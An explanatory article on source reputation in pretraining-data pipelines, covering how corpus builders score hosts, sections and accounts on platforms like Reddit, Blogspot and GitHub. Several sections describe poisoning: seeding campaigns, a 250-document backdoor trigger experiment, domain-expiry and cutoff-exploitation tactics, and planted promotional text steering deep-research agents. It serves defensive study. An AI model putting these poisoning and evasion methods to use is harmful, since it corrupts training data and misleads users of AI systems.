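# Source Reputation on User-Generated Content Platforms: Trusting the Host, the Section, the Account or the Document

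## What source reputation is and why shared platforms complicate it

A large language model first learns from a pretraining corpus, a body of text that comes mostly from public web pages and is too large for anyone to read through. Corpus builders therefore use programs to sort the pages, based on the text of a page, its origin, or both. Source reputation is a score or label that they attach to the origin of a text and use to decide whether, or how heavily, a model trains on that text.

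Reputation is easiest to handle when one organisation is responsible for everything at one web address. This is not the case on user-generated content platforms ("platforms" from here on) such as Reddit, Medium, GitHub, Substack and blog hosts, where many unrelated people publish under one operator's address.

### From web page to training text

Most open corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A program extracts the main text of each page and discards menus, footers and advertisements. Filters then drop pages that are in the wrong language, fail simple rules about length or repetition, or get low scores from a quality classifier, a small model that rates a document's text without regard to who wrote it. Deduplication removes copies. Finally, the builders mix the remaining web text with other collections, such as code or scientific papers, in proportions they choose.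 The order of these steps differs from team to team.

*CuraWeb* (2026) describes an English corpus drawn from twelve years of Common Crawl. Removing exact copies reduced the 184.9 billion raw documents to 41.4 billion. The developers then filtered by source, using a blacklist of web addresses that host spam and adult content, which removed about one document in eighteen and left 39.1 billion. Text-based rules usually remove far more. For *Olmo 3* (2025), an openly documented model, the rule-based steps, including a filter on web addresses, removed 76% of the pool.

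Builders can judge a source at almost any step. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) did so before filtering, by taking only a subset of Common Crawl considered high in value. The judgement can also be the first filter, as in the Hindi pipeline of *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026), which starts with a blocklist of web addresses called "source screening". At mixing, builders may give a favoured source extra weight. They also adopt judgements that other people made. *OPEN-1B* (2026) assembled about 450 billion tokens (word fragments), roughly 80% of them from the web, out of four public collections, and relied on the quality pipelines of those collections instead of filtering everything again. It therefore inherited any mistakes about sources in the earlier work.

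Source reputation matters because a classifier that grades only the text can pass fluent, well-formatted falsehoods. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested the output of Poison Fountain, a service that feeds crawlers plausible text and code with deliberate errors. They found fabricated facts, misused programming interfaces or broken logic in 66.5% of the code samples, yet 93.6% passed a public filtering pipeline for code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary GitHub files. They also tested crawler tarpits, programs that trap crawlers in endless generated pages. Adding a full stop to the end of each paragraph raised the share of tarpit text that survived filtering from 16.4% to 91.9%. Little of this material has been shown to reach a finished training set (the team found one tarpit page in FineWeb, a widely used one), but the pass rates suggest that text filters alone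 will not reliably catch deliberate falsehoods. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that the filters also grade whole documents, so a page passes or fails together with any comments strangers have left on it.

### How a reputation works

Library scientists faced the same problem earlier with human readers. In their paper *Wikipedia*, Sahut and Tricot (2017) distinguish credibility, which a reader grants to a piece of information, from trust, which a reader grants to a source that seems able to produce credible information. Credible information builds trust in its source, and that trust makes what the source publishes next more credible.

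A corpus builder's reputation score works in the same two steps. The builder grades some pages from a source and averages the grades, then applies that average to a page nobody has graded, or lets it override the page's own grade. Some builders skip the first step. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), a study of how language models handle conflicting sources, uses an older distinction between presumed credibility, which comes from general assumptions about a kind of source, and reputed credibility, which comes from third-party reports. A rule that favours government sites relies on presumed credibility, while a blocklist copied from another project relies on reputed credibility. Such a blocklist is often reliable, but its user may never have looked at a page from any site on it.

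Platforms complicate the downward step because it depends on what the builder treats as "the source". There are five candidates for this unit of trust. Suppose an account with the invented name fern_and_fig replies to a question about yellow leaves in a Reddit community for houseplants. The reply belongs to all five units at once.

| Unit of trust | For this reply | Whose writing shares the score |
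|---|---|---|
| Host, the full machine name in a web address | www.reddit.com | Everyone who posts on Reddit |
| Section, a part of a platform with its own address | The houseplant community (a "subreddit") | Everyone who posts in that community |
| Account, the identity under which someone publishes | fern_and_fig | That account alone, on every subject it writes about |
| Document, one page | The page with the question and all its replies | The questioner and everyone who replied |
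| Fragment, a part of a page by one author | The reply itself | Nobody else |

The granularity of a reputation score is the size of the unit it applies to. On a personal website, the host, the account and usually the document all trace back to one person, so it hardly matters which of them carries the score. It matters on Reddit, where one host serves many people's accounts. Platforms also divide their content differently. A section is a code repository on GitHub and a publication on Medium. On Blogspot, each blog has its own host name, such as alice.blogspot.com, so the host and the account are nearly the same.

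### Publishers and open platforms

A newspaper's past record is evidence about tomorrow's article because the same process produces both. Editors choose the writers, read the copy and answer for mistakes. On a shared platform, the operator and volunteer moderators may delete some material after it appears, but nobody selects the authors beforehand. The platform's average quality therefore describes the people who have posted so far, and the next person may not resemble them.

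Readers sometimes judge an article too harshly because of the platform it appears on. Sahut and Tricot review experiments in which people rated articles under the Wikipedia name as less credible than articles under the Britannica name, a gap that the articles' quality did not explain. A corpus builder who blocks a whole platform because some of its users post rubbish makes the same kind of error on a larger scale. This causes collateral loss, the removal of honest text because it is judged together with bad text.

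Editors don't permanently guarantee a source's quality either, because its reputation is attached to a name, and the name can get a new owner. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) studied image datasets that consist of lists of web addresses. Some of the registered domains in those addresses (the part of a host name that a person buys from a registrar) had expired, so anyone could buy them and serve new content to whoever downloaded the dataset next. The team calculated that they could have controlled 0.01% of either of two popular datasets for 60 dollars. They also found a weakness in how the site Wikipedia is copied into datasets. Wikipedia's editors undo vandalism within minutes on average, but the copying schedule was predictable, so an edit made just before the copy would stay in the dataset after the live page had been corrected.

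An attacker who wants to publish under a newspaper's domain has to wait for the domain to lapse, while publishing under a platform's domain only requires signing up. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, assume an attacker with no special access, who comments on a Reddit thread or edits a wiki as any visitor could. Their experiments test AI agents that search the web while answering a question and don't measure what gets into training data, but an attacker can use the same kinds of posts and edits to target either.

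### Seeding and its motives

Seeding means publishing text in a coordinated way so that future models will train on it. Some commercial campaigns come close to this. In 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, the moderators of r/biohackers, a community about supplements and longevity, accuse sellers of peptides and hormone therapy of covertly filling it with posts for chatbots to repeat. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents lists the episode as *AI-Driven Spam Campaigns Manipulate Reddit to Influence Chatbot Outputs* (2026). The sellers were trying to influence AI search answers, and neither account establishes that the posts reached a training set. The best-known seeding is political and comes from the Pravda network of pro-Kremlin websites. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from DFRLab, a research group that tracks influence operations, counts roughly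 40,000 of the network's English-language pages in Common Crawl by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. Other people want to shape how models behave. Silverbook proposed this in *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice* and has produced 5,000 novels with a friendly AI character. The website *Write the Future Sentient Beings Deserve* invites visitors to generate stories about AI that cares for animals and digital minds, and publishes them as future training data. Poison Fountain's aim is sabotage.

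How well any of this works is uncertain. DFRLab also found nearly 10,000 archived pages from another Russian operation, but could not get Meta's large model Llama 3.1 405B to reproduce any of its articles. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) put 13 prompts about Kremlin claims to four chatbots, repeatedly and from two countries, and only 5% of the 416 answers supported the false claim. The answers that cited Pravda sites came almost entirely from narrow questions that reputable outlets had not covered. The team attributes them more to this shortage of good sources than to deliberate manipulation. The audit is small, dates from April 2025, and tested chatbots with web search, so it cannot rule out an effect through training.

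For source reputation, the important difference between these campaigns is where they publish. The Pravda network runs its own websites, so a builder who knows their names can drop them. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a model for European languages, reports doing so. Posts in r/biohackers are hosted on Reddit, so a list of bad hosts can remove them only by removing all of Reddit.

### How many documents a campaign needs

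A campaign would have little chance if it had to supply a fixed percentage of the corpus, because corpora run to hundreds of billions of tokens. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether attackers need a fixed percentage by training models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each model saw about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, and the team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text and repeated each combination three times with different randomization, for a total of 72 models.

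The poison was meant to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a trigger phrase, in this case writing gibberish. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The team measured the gibberish by its perplexity, which is high when text is improbable, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as success.

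The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not weaken the attack.

This is strong evidence for a narrow claim. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment on a model that switched from English to German after a trigger, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. More important for seeding, honest pages have little reason to contain the trigger phrase, so the attacker's documents have almost no competition over what should follow it. A claim that some peptide is safe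 has to compete with everything else the corpus contains on the subject, and the number of pages it needs may well depend on how much of that there is. DFRLab cites the same experiment as proof that 250 documents can compromise a large model's answers, which is a broader claim than the finding that they can make a model produce gibberish after a trigger. The figure is better read as a reason to take small campaigns seriously than as an estimate of how many documents it takes to change a model's opinions.

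### A running example

Suppose a crawl has collected 2,000,000 pages from one platform, and these pages come from 100,000 accounts in 5,000 shared communities. These numbers, and the ones that follow, are invented for illustration. A quality classifier grades every page between 0 and 1, and the mean grade is 0.70. The corpus builder's acceptance cutoff is 0.60. A campaign wants 250 of its own pages in the corpus.

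An average account then has 20 pages and an average community has 400. The campaign's target is one in every 8,000 pages on the platform, about as many as a dozen ordinary accounts write in total.

In its simplest form, the reputation of a unit is the mean grade of the *n* pages inside it:

R = (q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ) / n

The builder keeps a page if the R of its unit is at least 0.60. If the unit is the document, *n* is 1 and R is the page's own grade. If the unit is the host, *n* is 2,000,000 and R is 0.70 for every page on it. The campaign's pages are the same in both cases, and the builder has changed only which other pages count as evidence about them.

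How useful a unit is to the campaign depends on who can publish inside it and how much reputation a newcomer inherits. Only staff and chosen contributors can publish on a newspaper's host, but anyone with an email address can publish on an open platform, and one party can open many accounts that pass for independent people (Sybil accounts). A first article in a good newspaper gets the newspaper's whole reputation on the day it appears, while a first post from a new account gets none if the builder assigns reputation by account and ignores the levels above it.

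Letting anyone post is dangerous only when newcomers also start with a good reputation. A newspaper can safely give a newcomer its full reputation because its editors control who gets in. A platform can safely let everyone in if newcomers start with no credit, although this puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage. A campaign needs a unit that is open to all and generous to new arrivals. On the invented platform, the host is such a unit, because a page posted by an hour-old account starts with a score of 0.70.

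## How a page is assigned to a source

A score for a host or an account is useful only if a program can tell which host or account a page came from. Across billions of pages, the program relies mostly on the web address. Some platforms put the author's name in the address and others don't, so a builder's ability to judge accounts depends partly on choices platform engineers made for unrelated reasons.

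### Reading an address

A web address consists mainly of a host name and a path. In `alice.blogspot.com/2025/03/yellow-leaves.html`, the host is everything before the first slash, and the path is the rest. A host name is read from right to left. Here, "com" is the top-level domain, "blogspot" is the name Google holds under it for its Blogger service, and "alice" identifies one blog. Paths have no common order because each site's software lays them out in its own way.

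Suppose Alice's post deals with the same problem as the Reddit thread in which fern_and_fig replied. Both addresses in this table are invented.

| Step | `alice.blogspot.com/2025/03/yellow-leaves.html` | `www.reddit.com/r/houseplants/comments/1abcde/yellow_leaves/` |
|---|---|---|
| Host | alice.blogspot.com | www.reddit.com |
| Registered domain | blogspot.com | reddit.com |
| Section | None | houseplants, from the path |
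| Account | alice, if one person runs the blog | Not in the address |

A program can extract the host by splitting the page's address at the right characters. The registered domain is harder to extract because the number of parts varies. For instance, example.com has two parts and example.co.uk has three. A program that always kept the last two parts would assign every firm with a .co.uk domain to co.uk.

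A program needs a separate rule for each platform to identify the section and the account. In a Reddit URL, the word after `/r/` is the community. On GitHub, the first word of the path is usually the account that owns a repository and the second is the repository. But GitHub also uses first words such as "topics" for its own pages, so a rule that doesn't exclude these words would mistake "topics" for an account. GitHub and Reddit ignore capitalization in these names, and a program that doesn't do the same will split one community's record in two.

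### The Public Suffix List

Programs find a page's registered domain using the Public Suffix List, a file of all known public suffixes. A public suffix is an ending under which people can register names directly, such as com or co.uk. The registered domain is the suffix plus the part just before it.

Browser makers needed this list before corpus builders did. A cookie is data that a website stores in a visitor's browser and may share among its own subdomains. The browser has to stop a British firm from setting a cookie for all of co.uk, because every other site registered there would then receive it. Netscape's original cookie specification handled this by counting the dots in a domain name. *History of the Public Suffix List* (2021) describes how Mozilla, the organisation behind Firefox, replaced a collection of such rules with an explicit list in 2005 and 2006.

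Companies had meanwhile begun to offer names under their own domains. The browser maker Opera gave each user of its Unite web server a name under operaunite.com, which joined the Public Suffix List in November 2009. Google's appspot.com, for hosted applications, and blogspot.com followed, although the maintainers removed blogspot.com for two years. In 2011 they discussed how such domains differ from national registries, and then split the list into two divisions.

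The "ICANN" division holds endings that registries run under the authority of ICANN, the body that coordinates top-level domains. The "private" division holds endings that owners of ordinary domains have submitted. The Public Suffix List invites submissions from owners who issue subdomains to "mutually-untrusting parties". "Private" refers to who owns the ending, and anyone may still be able to publish there. For example, GitHub lets any user have a site at a name ending in github.io.

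A program that uses only the ICANN division can identify the name somebody registered. Adding the private division also lets it identify names whose owners let other people publish under them, which matters more for source reputation. If blogspot.com counts as a suffix, for example, alice.blogspot.com is treated as a separate domain from every other Blogspot blog. Most applications use both divisions without distinguishing between them, according to Mozilla's survey of the list's uses, but some leave out the private one. Crawler-Commons' *EffectiveTldFinder*, part of a toolkit for building web crawlers, has an option to do this.

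The private division of the Public Suffix List has included github.io, appspot.com and blogspot.com, but it can omit a platform that gives every writer a subdomain, because entries depend on the owner's request. A builder who wants to separate the newsletters on substack.com should check for an entry in the version of the list being used and add a rule by hand if there is none. An entry would help little for github.com, reddit.com and medium.com, where most authors share one host. According to the list, some firewalls reject a rule allowing every host under github.io but accept the same rule for github.com.

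The list's maintainers also remove entries. They had removed Blogger's country addresses, such as blogspot.co.uk, according to a March 2025 update to *publicsuffix*, a library for the Go programming language that includes a copy of the list. A program that uses both divisions would treat each blog under blogspot.co.uk as a separate domain if it had an older copy, but would group them all under blogspot.co.uk if it had the newer one, because only co.uk still counts as a suffix.

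Old crawls contain addresses of that kind, so the result depends on which edition of the suffix list a builder installed. In *Time aware web-graphs* (Baranawal, 2021), a thread on Common Crawl's mailing list, the engineer Sebastian Nagel recommended that anyone merging its periodic maps of web links use a version of the list from the same period as the crawls. A commenter at the browser company Brave, pes10k (2025), reports that research there found many tools relying on very old copies, often because they bundle a copy and never update it.

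### Which level Common Crawl uses

Common Crawl publishes two graphs of the links between sites. The nodes are host names in the host graph and registered domains in the domain graph. Nagel (2017) announced the first domain graph in *Now Available* and wrote that it accepted only ICANN suffixes, so it would count foo.blogspot.com, for example, as blogspot.com. The host graph keeps foo.blogspot.com as a separate node.

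Common Crawl has since marked that announcement as obsolete, but the rule appears to have survived. Nagel described it the same way when answering Miraz (2022) in *i want all domains and subdomains*. The clearest recent evidence comes from Common Crawl's index of crawled pages, which is separate from the graphs. Hugging Face's *The April 2026 web, by the numbers* explains that registered domains in the index still follow ICANN suffixes, "so blogspot.com is all Blogger blogs combined". It would be odd for Common Crawl to use a different rule for its graphs, but the release notes don't settle the point. *Host- and Domain-Level Web Graphs May, June, and July 2026* (2026) gives the exact version of the suffix list behind the newest graphs, but not which division of the list they use.

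Common Crawl also computes ranks from the links in both graphs. In the domain graph, all blogs on Blogger share one rank, including new ones.

A builder doesn't have to group pages by registered domain, because Common Crawl's *URL Index* has separate columns for each page's host, registered domain, "private domain" and path. Switching from the registered domain to the private domain changes one word in a database query, and for blogs on a listed suffix it assigns trust to each blog instead of the whole platform. Builders can easily get into the habit of grouping by registered domain, though. Greg Lindahl of Common Crawl, replying to Shukayev (2024) in *Definition of domain*, pointed to tldextract, a Python library that ignores private suffixes by default.

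Whether a page is assigned to its host or its registered domain makes little difference for most of the web, but it matters on platforms. The May 2026 crawl reached 41.4 million hosts under 33.9 million registered domains, or about 1.2 hosts per domain (Common Crawl, 2026). The graphs have more nodes, with 240.4 million hosts and 118.0 million domains in the latest release, because they combine three crawls and include sites that the crawler only saw in links.

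### How many pages each host holds

Common Crawl publishes counts for the 500 registered domains with the most pages in its December 2025 crawl, CC-MAIN-2025-51. The last column here is calculated by division.

| Registered domain | Pages | Hosts | Pages per host |
|---|---|---|---|
| blogspot.com | 19,366,654 | 243,824 | 79 |
| fandom.com | 1,447,435 | 8,944 | 162 |
| github.io | 292,857 | 26,018 | 11 |
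| wixsite.com | 282,467 | 84,530 | 3 |
| substack.com | 266,305 | 41,284 | 6 |
| github.com | 248,995 | 42 | 5,900 |

Blogspot is the largest domain in the crawl, with more than four times as many pages as Wikipedia and almost 0.9% of all pages collected. A single score for blogspot.com covers 19 million pages by a very large number of people. Scoring each host separately produces almost a quarter of a million scores, each based on an average of 79 pages.

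On Substack, the same split leaves an average of about six pages per newsletter, which is little evidence for a score. A few busy newsletters may account for many of those pages, which the average doesn't show.

Splitting github.com by host would leave nearly all its users together, because repositories share the main host. Its 42 hosts include special-purpose ones such as gist.github.com, for short snippets. Splitting by host works better for github.io, where GitHub publishes users' own websites, which divides into 26,018 hosts.

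A separate host does not always mean a separate author. On Fandom, which hosts wikis for fans of films, games and books, each wiki usually has its own host name, but many people edit it, so the host is effectively a section.

The invented campaign from the running example wants 250 pages in the corpus. At the averages above, the crawler would collect that many from about three ordinary Blogspot blogs, 22 github.io sites or 39 Substack newsletters. The crawler doesn't fetch every page, so the campaign would have to publish more than 250. If it opened new Blogspot blogs, each would be a new host with no record, but a builder who scores registered domains would give them all the score of blogspot.com.

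### Where the author's name appears

A general method can extract the host and registered domain from any address, but not the account, whose position varies by platform.

| Platform | Usual form of address | Where the author shows |
|---|---|---|
| Blogger | `name.blogspot.com/year/month/title.html` | The blog's name is in the host; the writer's display name is in the page text |
| Substack | `name.substack.com/p/title` | The newsletter's name is in the host; individual writers and commenters are in the page text |
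| Medium | `medium.com/@name/title`, `name.medium.com/title` or `medium.com/publication/title` | In the path or the host, except that a story in a publication shows its author only in the page text |
| GitHub | `github.com/owner/repository` | The owner is in the path; contributors and commenters are in the page text |
| Reddit | `www.reddit.com/r/community/comments/id/title/` | Only in the page text |

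On Blogger and Substack, a builder can often treat the host as the account without reading the page. This works when one person writes everything, but not for a blog with several writers or a newsletter full of readers' comments. On Medium, whether a story's address identifies its writer depends on whether a publication carried the story. A GitHub path identifies the repository's owner, who may have written none of the file. The project's history records a name and an email address for every change, but contributors can type in any name, so that field is weaker evidence than the account that uploaded the change.

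Reddit is the hardest case because the address of a thread includes the community and the title but no account, and even a link to a single comment adds only a code for the comment. To assign fern_and_fig's reply to its author, a program has to find the name next to the reply in the page. It has to do this before menus are stripped out, because that step may also remove the line with the author's name. Without the names, several people's replies look like one piece of prose, and nobody can recover an account score from the corpus alone.

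A platform's programming interface (API), which lets software request data directly, supplies the account name in a labelled field. On Reddit and GitHub it also supplies a permanent account identifier that normal readers don't see. The identifier matters on GitHub because users can change their names, and someone else can then claim the old one. A record filed under the old name would pass to its new holder, much as an expired web domain's reputation passes to whoever buys it.

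### One author at several addresses

An author's work can also reach a crawl under several addresses, in part because a site can use more than one host name. Reddit, for example, serves its threads at www.reddit.com and, in an older design, at old.reddit.com. The page index keeps host names as they appear in the address, as Nagel explained to Alby (2021) in *Number of unique Hosts in CommonCrawl*. The graphs drop a leading "www." but would still treat old.reddit.com as a separate host. Grouping by registered domain solves this problem for Reddit but merges separate blogs on Blogspot, so no single level suits both.

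Blogger's country addresses had a similar effect. For some years Blogger redirected readers to a version of a blog under their own country's domain, so one blog could appear as both alice.blogspot.com and alice.blogspot.co.uk. A builder who scores hosts would count these as two blogs and split the record between them.

Custom domains are harder to trace back to a platform. Blogger, Substack, Medium and GitHub's website service all let users publish under a domain they have bought. Alice could move her blog to her own domain while Google went on serving the pages, and a program that reads only addresses would treat it as a new site, separate from Blogger. The figure of 266,305 pages for substack.com leaves out newsletters that use their own domains, and it doesn't show how many there are.

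A builder can reconnect some of these addresses. A platform often redirects the old address to the new one, and the index has a column for redirects. Many pages also include a preferred address in their code for search engines. Medium ends each story's address with a code that stays the same when the story moves into a publication. The index also holds a fingerprint of each page's content, which catches exact copies but misses those that differ by even one character.

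This matching determines how easily an author can shed a record. An honest blogger who moves to a new domain loses the benefit of years of good pages unless the builder connects the two addresses. A campaign whose Blogspot pages have earned a low score can escape that score by buying a new domain and leaving out the redirect and preferred address that would connect it to the old pages. The new domain helps the campaign only if builders treat unknown domains generously. Builders also need to be careful with declared links, because if they accepted a page's own claim to belong to a respected site, anyone could borrow that site's reputation.

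### Why Reddit and Medium are missing from the top 500

Reddit.com, medium.com and the blog host wordpress.com are missing from Common Crawl's list of its 500 largest domains for December 2025. The last domain on the list has 77,909 pages, so each of the three has fewer.

These are large sites, and the explanation has more to do with access than with size. A website can publish a robots.txt file asking crawlers to stay away from some or all of its pages. Common Crawl warns that popular domains "tend to be underrepresented" because its crawler obeys these files and limits its requests to avoid overloading servers. For Reddit, the cause is fairly clear. In mid-2024 the company changed its robots.txt to shut out crawlers in general and reserved access for companies that had made agreements with it, so a crawler that obeys the file gets almost nothing.

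The reason for Medium's low count is less certain. The company announced in 2023 that it would by default refuse to let AI companies train on its writers' stories, which is consistent with blocking Common Crawl. Rate limits and bot defences could also lower the count, and stories on custom domains would be counted under those domains. Common Crawl archives the robots.txt files it receives and the requests that fail, so a builder could check which of these applied in a given month.

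Training data can include pages from a site that is missing from recent crawls. A corpus like CuraWeb draws on twelve years of crawls, and pages collected before a site blocked crawlers stay in the archive. People also copy Reddit threads onto other websites, where the threads are attributed to the copying site's host and usually lose any link to the original account. Blocking therefore leaves builders of open corpora with an old and partial sample of Reddit, and few ways to check what later happened to a post or its author.

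### What a licensed feed could add

Some companies buy access to a platform's data. Reddit announced agreements with Google in February 2024 and OpenAI in May 2024, and both include access to its data interface. The feeds may resemble Reddit's ordinary developer interface, which returns each comment as a separate record with its author, time, community, votes and the comment it answers. In that format, the reply by fern_and_fig would arrive already separated from the question and the other replies.

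A request for the account returns its creation date and accumulated votes. A builder could use these to distinguish an account opened this morning from one that has been active for nine years, which isn't possible from the thread's address.

Information about removals may be the most valuable part of a feed. A crawler copies a thread once, and if the moderators delete an advertisement for peptides an hour later, the copy still contains it. Someone with a feed can check again after a week, drop whatever has been removed, and count removals against the account or the community. A feed that delivers posts within seconds and is never rechecked is worse than a slow crawl, because it supplies posts before any moderator has seen them.

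Even a full feed would not always show who wrote a post. When someone deletes a Reddit account, the posts can remain without the author's name, though an older crawl may still have it. The ordinary interface also doesn't reveal the network addresses or devices behind accounts, which Reddit can use to detect one person running fifty of them. To a licensee, fifty Sybil accounts with different names and plausible histories would look like fifty people unless their writing or timing revealed the connection.

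Little is known about how Google and OpenAI use the data. Their announcements described the access as structured and up to date, and mentioned both showing Reddit content in products and improving models. They did not cover which fields the companies receive, whether text deleted from Reddit is also removed from data already set aside for training, or whether either company weights a comment by the account that wrote it.

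## Trust given to the whole host

The host is the easiest unit of trust to use because a program can read its name from any web address. Judgements about whole hosts affect a corpus in three ways. Builders drop every page from hosts on a blocklist, drop a host when too many of its pages fail a test, or rely on a crawler that prioritizes highly ranked hosts. Some of these rules apply to registered domains instead of hosts, which matters mainly for blogging platforms such as Blogspot.

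### Blocklists

In *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023) built a large English corpus from Common Crawl, first dropping pages from about 4.6 million blocklisted domains. A French university compiles the blocklist, usually called UT1, for universities that want to restrict browsing. All but about 50,000 of the entries the team used are adult sites. The team preferred to judge these pages by address because classifiers that read the text tend to remove too much writing from minority groups, and lists of banned words tend to catch medical and legal pages.

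To check the list, the team ran it on 832 million pages, and it matched 6.04 million (0.73%). The team then manually checked every entry that had matched more than 4,000 pages and found harmless sites among them, including pop-culture news sites and blogging platforms. Fewer than 100 entries were wrong, but they accounted for a significant share of the matched pages, so the team deleted them from its copy.

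A builder should count a list's mistakes in pages or authors rather than entries. An entry for a spam site usually removes one operator's pages, while an entry for a blogging platform removes the work of thousands of people, so even fewer than 100 mistakes in 4.6 million entries can matter. The team's check would also have left a small blog host with 3,000 matches on the list. And because the university updates the list regularly, anyone who downloads a newer version has to check it again.

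Corpus builders sometimes block a whole host for reasons other than distrust. Penedo and colleagues also excluded all of reddit.com, github.com, stackexchange.com and wikipedia.org because other builders already offered those sites as separate collections, and the team wanted to be able to combine its corpus with them without duplicates. A builder who copies this list without adding the collections loses Reddit and GitHub for a reason unrelated to their quality.

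Address filters remain standard. *From Data to Device* (2026), on a German-first model for phones, calls them common practice, and *K2-V2* (2025), on an openly documented model, lists address filtering as a separate stage. *Olmo 3* used the blocklists from RefinedWeb and FineWeb, which removed roughly 1% of its pool. *FLUX* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2026) compares each page's registered domain with the UT1 list before reading any text, which removes 0.26%. CuraWeb's blacklist removed between 5% and 6% of documents, so the choice of list matters. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025), on a multilingual model, also reports using UT1, so one wrong entry in that list can affect several corpora unless each team repeats the audit.

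Comparing registered domains causes a further problem on blog hosts. Suppose the list contains one adult blog, with the invented address badblog.blogspot.com. If the program shortens each Blogspot page's address to blogspot.com before looking it up, it finds no match and keeps the adult blog. If the builder also shortens the list's entries, that entry bans all of Blogspot. A program avoids both errors by looking up the full host name first and the registered domain second.

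The Lucie team also dropped pages from sites that had no robots.txt file or that barred Common Crawl's crawler as of July 2024. It did so to respect opt-outs under European copyright law, not to filter for quality. The rule still applies to the whole host, because the platform's operator writes the file, and an author on a platform that bars the crawler cannot opt back in.

### Cutoffs on the share of bad pages

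A builder can also judge a host by its own pages. Okazaki, Hattori and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models*, suspected that the UT1 list covered too few Japanese sites, so they also blocked any host where more than 0.1% of pages contained the name of a dating site or more than 0.5% contained a banned expression. They blocked two more sites by name. These were 5ch.net, a large anonymous message board, and Wikipedia, because they planned to take its text from Wikipedia's own download.

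These host rules removed 6.7% of the pages and 11.5% of the characters, reducing the corpus from 185.8 million pages to 173.4 million. Every removed page had already passed checks of its text for quality and duplication. The team acknowledged in a footnote that the block list included many harmless sites, which it accepted because it had set the thresholds to catch as much harmful material as possible.

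A cutoff of 0.5% is much stricter for small hosts than for large ones. One offending page is enough to remove a host with fewer than 200 pages, so a single post that quotes a banned expression would remove an average Blogspot blog, which has 79 crawled pages. Removing the invented platform with 2,000,000 pages would take more than 10,000 offending pages.

A hostile party could also exploit cutoffs of this kind. It could get the invented platform removed from future corpora by posting about 10,050 pages containing banned expressions. A seeding campaign would avoid those expressions, so its 250 pages would add nothing to the count.

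### Ranks that steer the crawl

The third kind of judgement happens before a builder receives any text. A crawler can't fetch the whole web, so it needs a way to choose. Common Crawl has used its link-based ranks for this. It computes two. PageRank gives a site credit for each link it receives, and more credit when the linking site itself ranks high. Harmonic centrality measures how close a site is to all the others:

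H(x) = sum over all other sites y of 1 / d(y, x)

Here d(y, x) is the number of links on the shortest path from y to x. If 1,000 sites link directly to a site and 10,000 more can reach it in two links, it scores 1,000 + 5,000 = 6,000.

Common Crawl used the ranks to choose where to look for new addresses, according to its announcements from 2018 and 2019. Its January 2019 crawl followed links up to six steps from the home pages of the 50 million top-ranked hosts and domains. Several 2018 crawls also took new addresses from the sitemaps and news feeds of hosts in the 60 million highest-ranking domains. The current mix of sources may differ.

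Because Blogger's blogs share one rank in the domain graph, selecting by domain lets an obscure blog benefit from links to famous ones. The benefit is limited, because the crawler used a blog's sitemap only if it had visited the blog before, and a fetched page must still pass the builder's filters. Rank also reflects popularity, not accuracy. Pages lost through ranking are harder to audit than pages lost to a blocklist, because a page the crawler never fetched leaves no text to inspect.

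### Seeded pages in a trusted host's average

A host's average takes in so many pages that a campaign barely changes it. If a campaign adds *m* pages with a mean grade of *s* to the invented platform, the new mean is:

R = (2,000,000 × 0.70 + m × s) / (2,000,000 + m)

Adding 250 pages that all score zero lowers the platform's mean score, R, to 1,400,000 / 2,000,250, or about 0.6999. This is still above the acceptance cutoff of 0.60, so a builder who judges only the host keeps all 250 pages. Zero is the worst case for the campaign. Pages fluent enough to score 0.80 would raise the mean very slightly.

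| Zero-graded pages added | New mean | Decision at a cutoff of 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.6999 | Keep every page |
| 25,000 | 0.6914 | Keep every page |
| 333,334 | Just under 0.60 | Drop every page |

The campaign would need more than 1,300 times as many pages to pull the host's average below the cutoff. A campaign of 250 zero-graded pages would pull a host with a mean of 0.70 below the cutoff only if the host had fewer than 1,500 pages of its own. A host average can therefore expose such a campaign on a small site, but not on a large platform.

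The opposite error occurs when a platform's mean is just below the cutoff. If the invented platform had averaged 0.59, the builder would have dropped all 2,000,000 pages and lost 100,000 authors, including those whose own pages scored 0.95. Moving the cutoff doesn't help, because it only changes which platforms the builder accepts or rejects whole. Some builders limit how many pages they take from each host, which reduces the amount of seeded text without identifying it.

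### Planted text on well-regarded platforms

Planted text can also benefit from being on a reputable platform when AI agents search the web. Zhang and colleagues put 176 questions to three open deep-research agents, which run many searches and then write a report with citations. Eight open platforms, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, supplied between 17% and 23% of the addresses the agents retrieved. More than half of those came from Reddit. The same threads often came back for differently worded questions on a topic, so an attacker could predict which page to target.

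The team then simulated an attack without posting anything online. Its software intercepted the search results and added about 13 words promoting a fictitious business or product to the open-platform page that each agent retrieved most often. When the search returned the altered page, 38% to 51% of the reports mentioned the fictitious name. In a second test, the team added about 130 words to the end of full Reddit threads. The added text made up 0.5% to 3.9% of what the agents retrieved, but when an agent had seen it, 30% to 53% of the reports mentioned the name. None of the three systems filtered text within a page.

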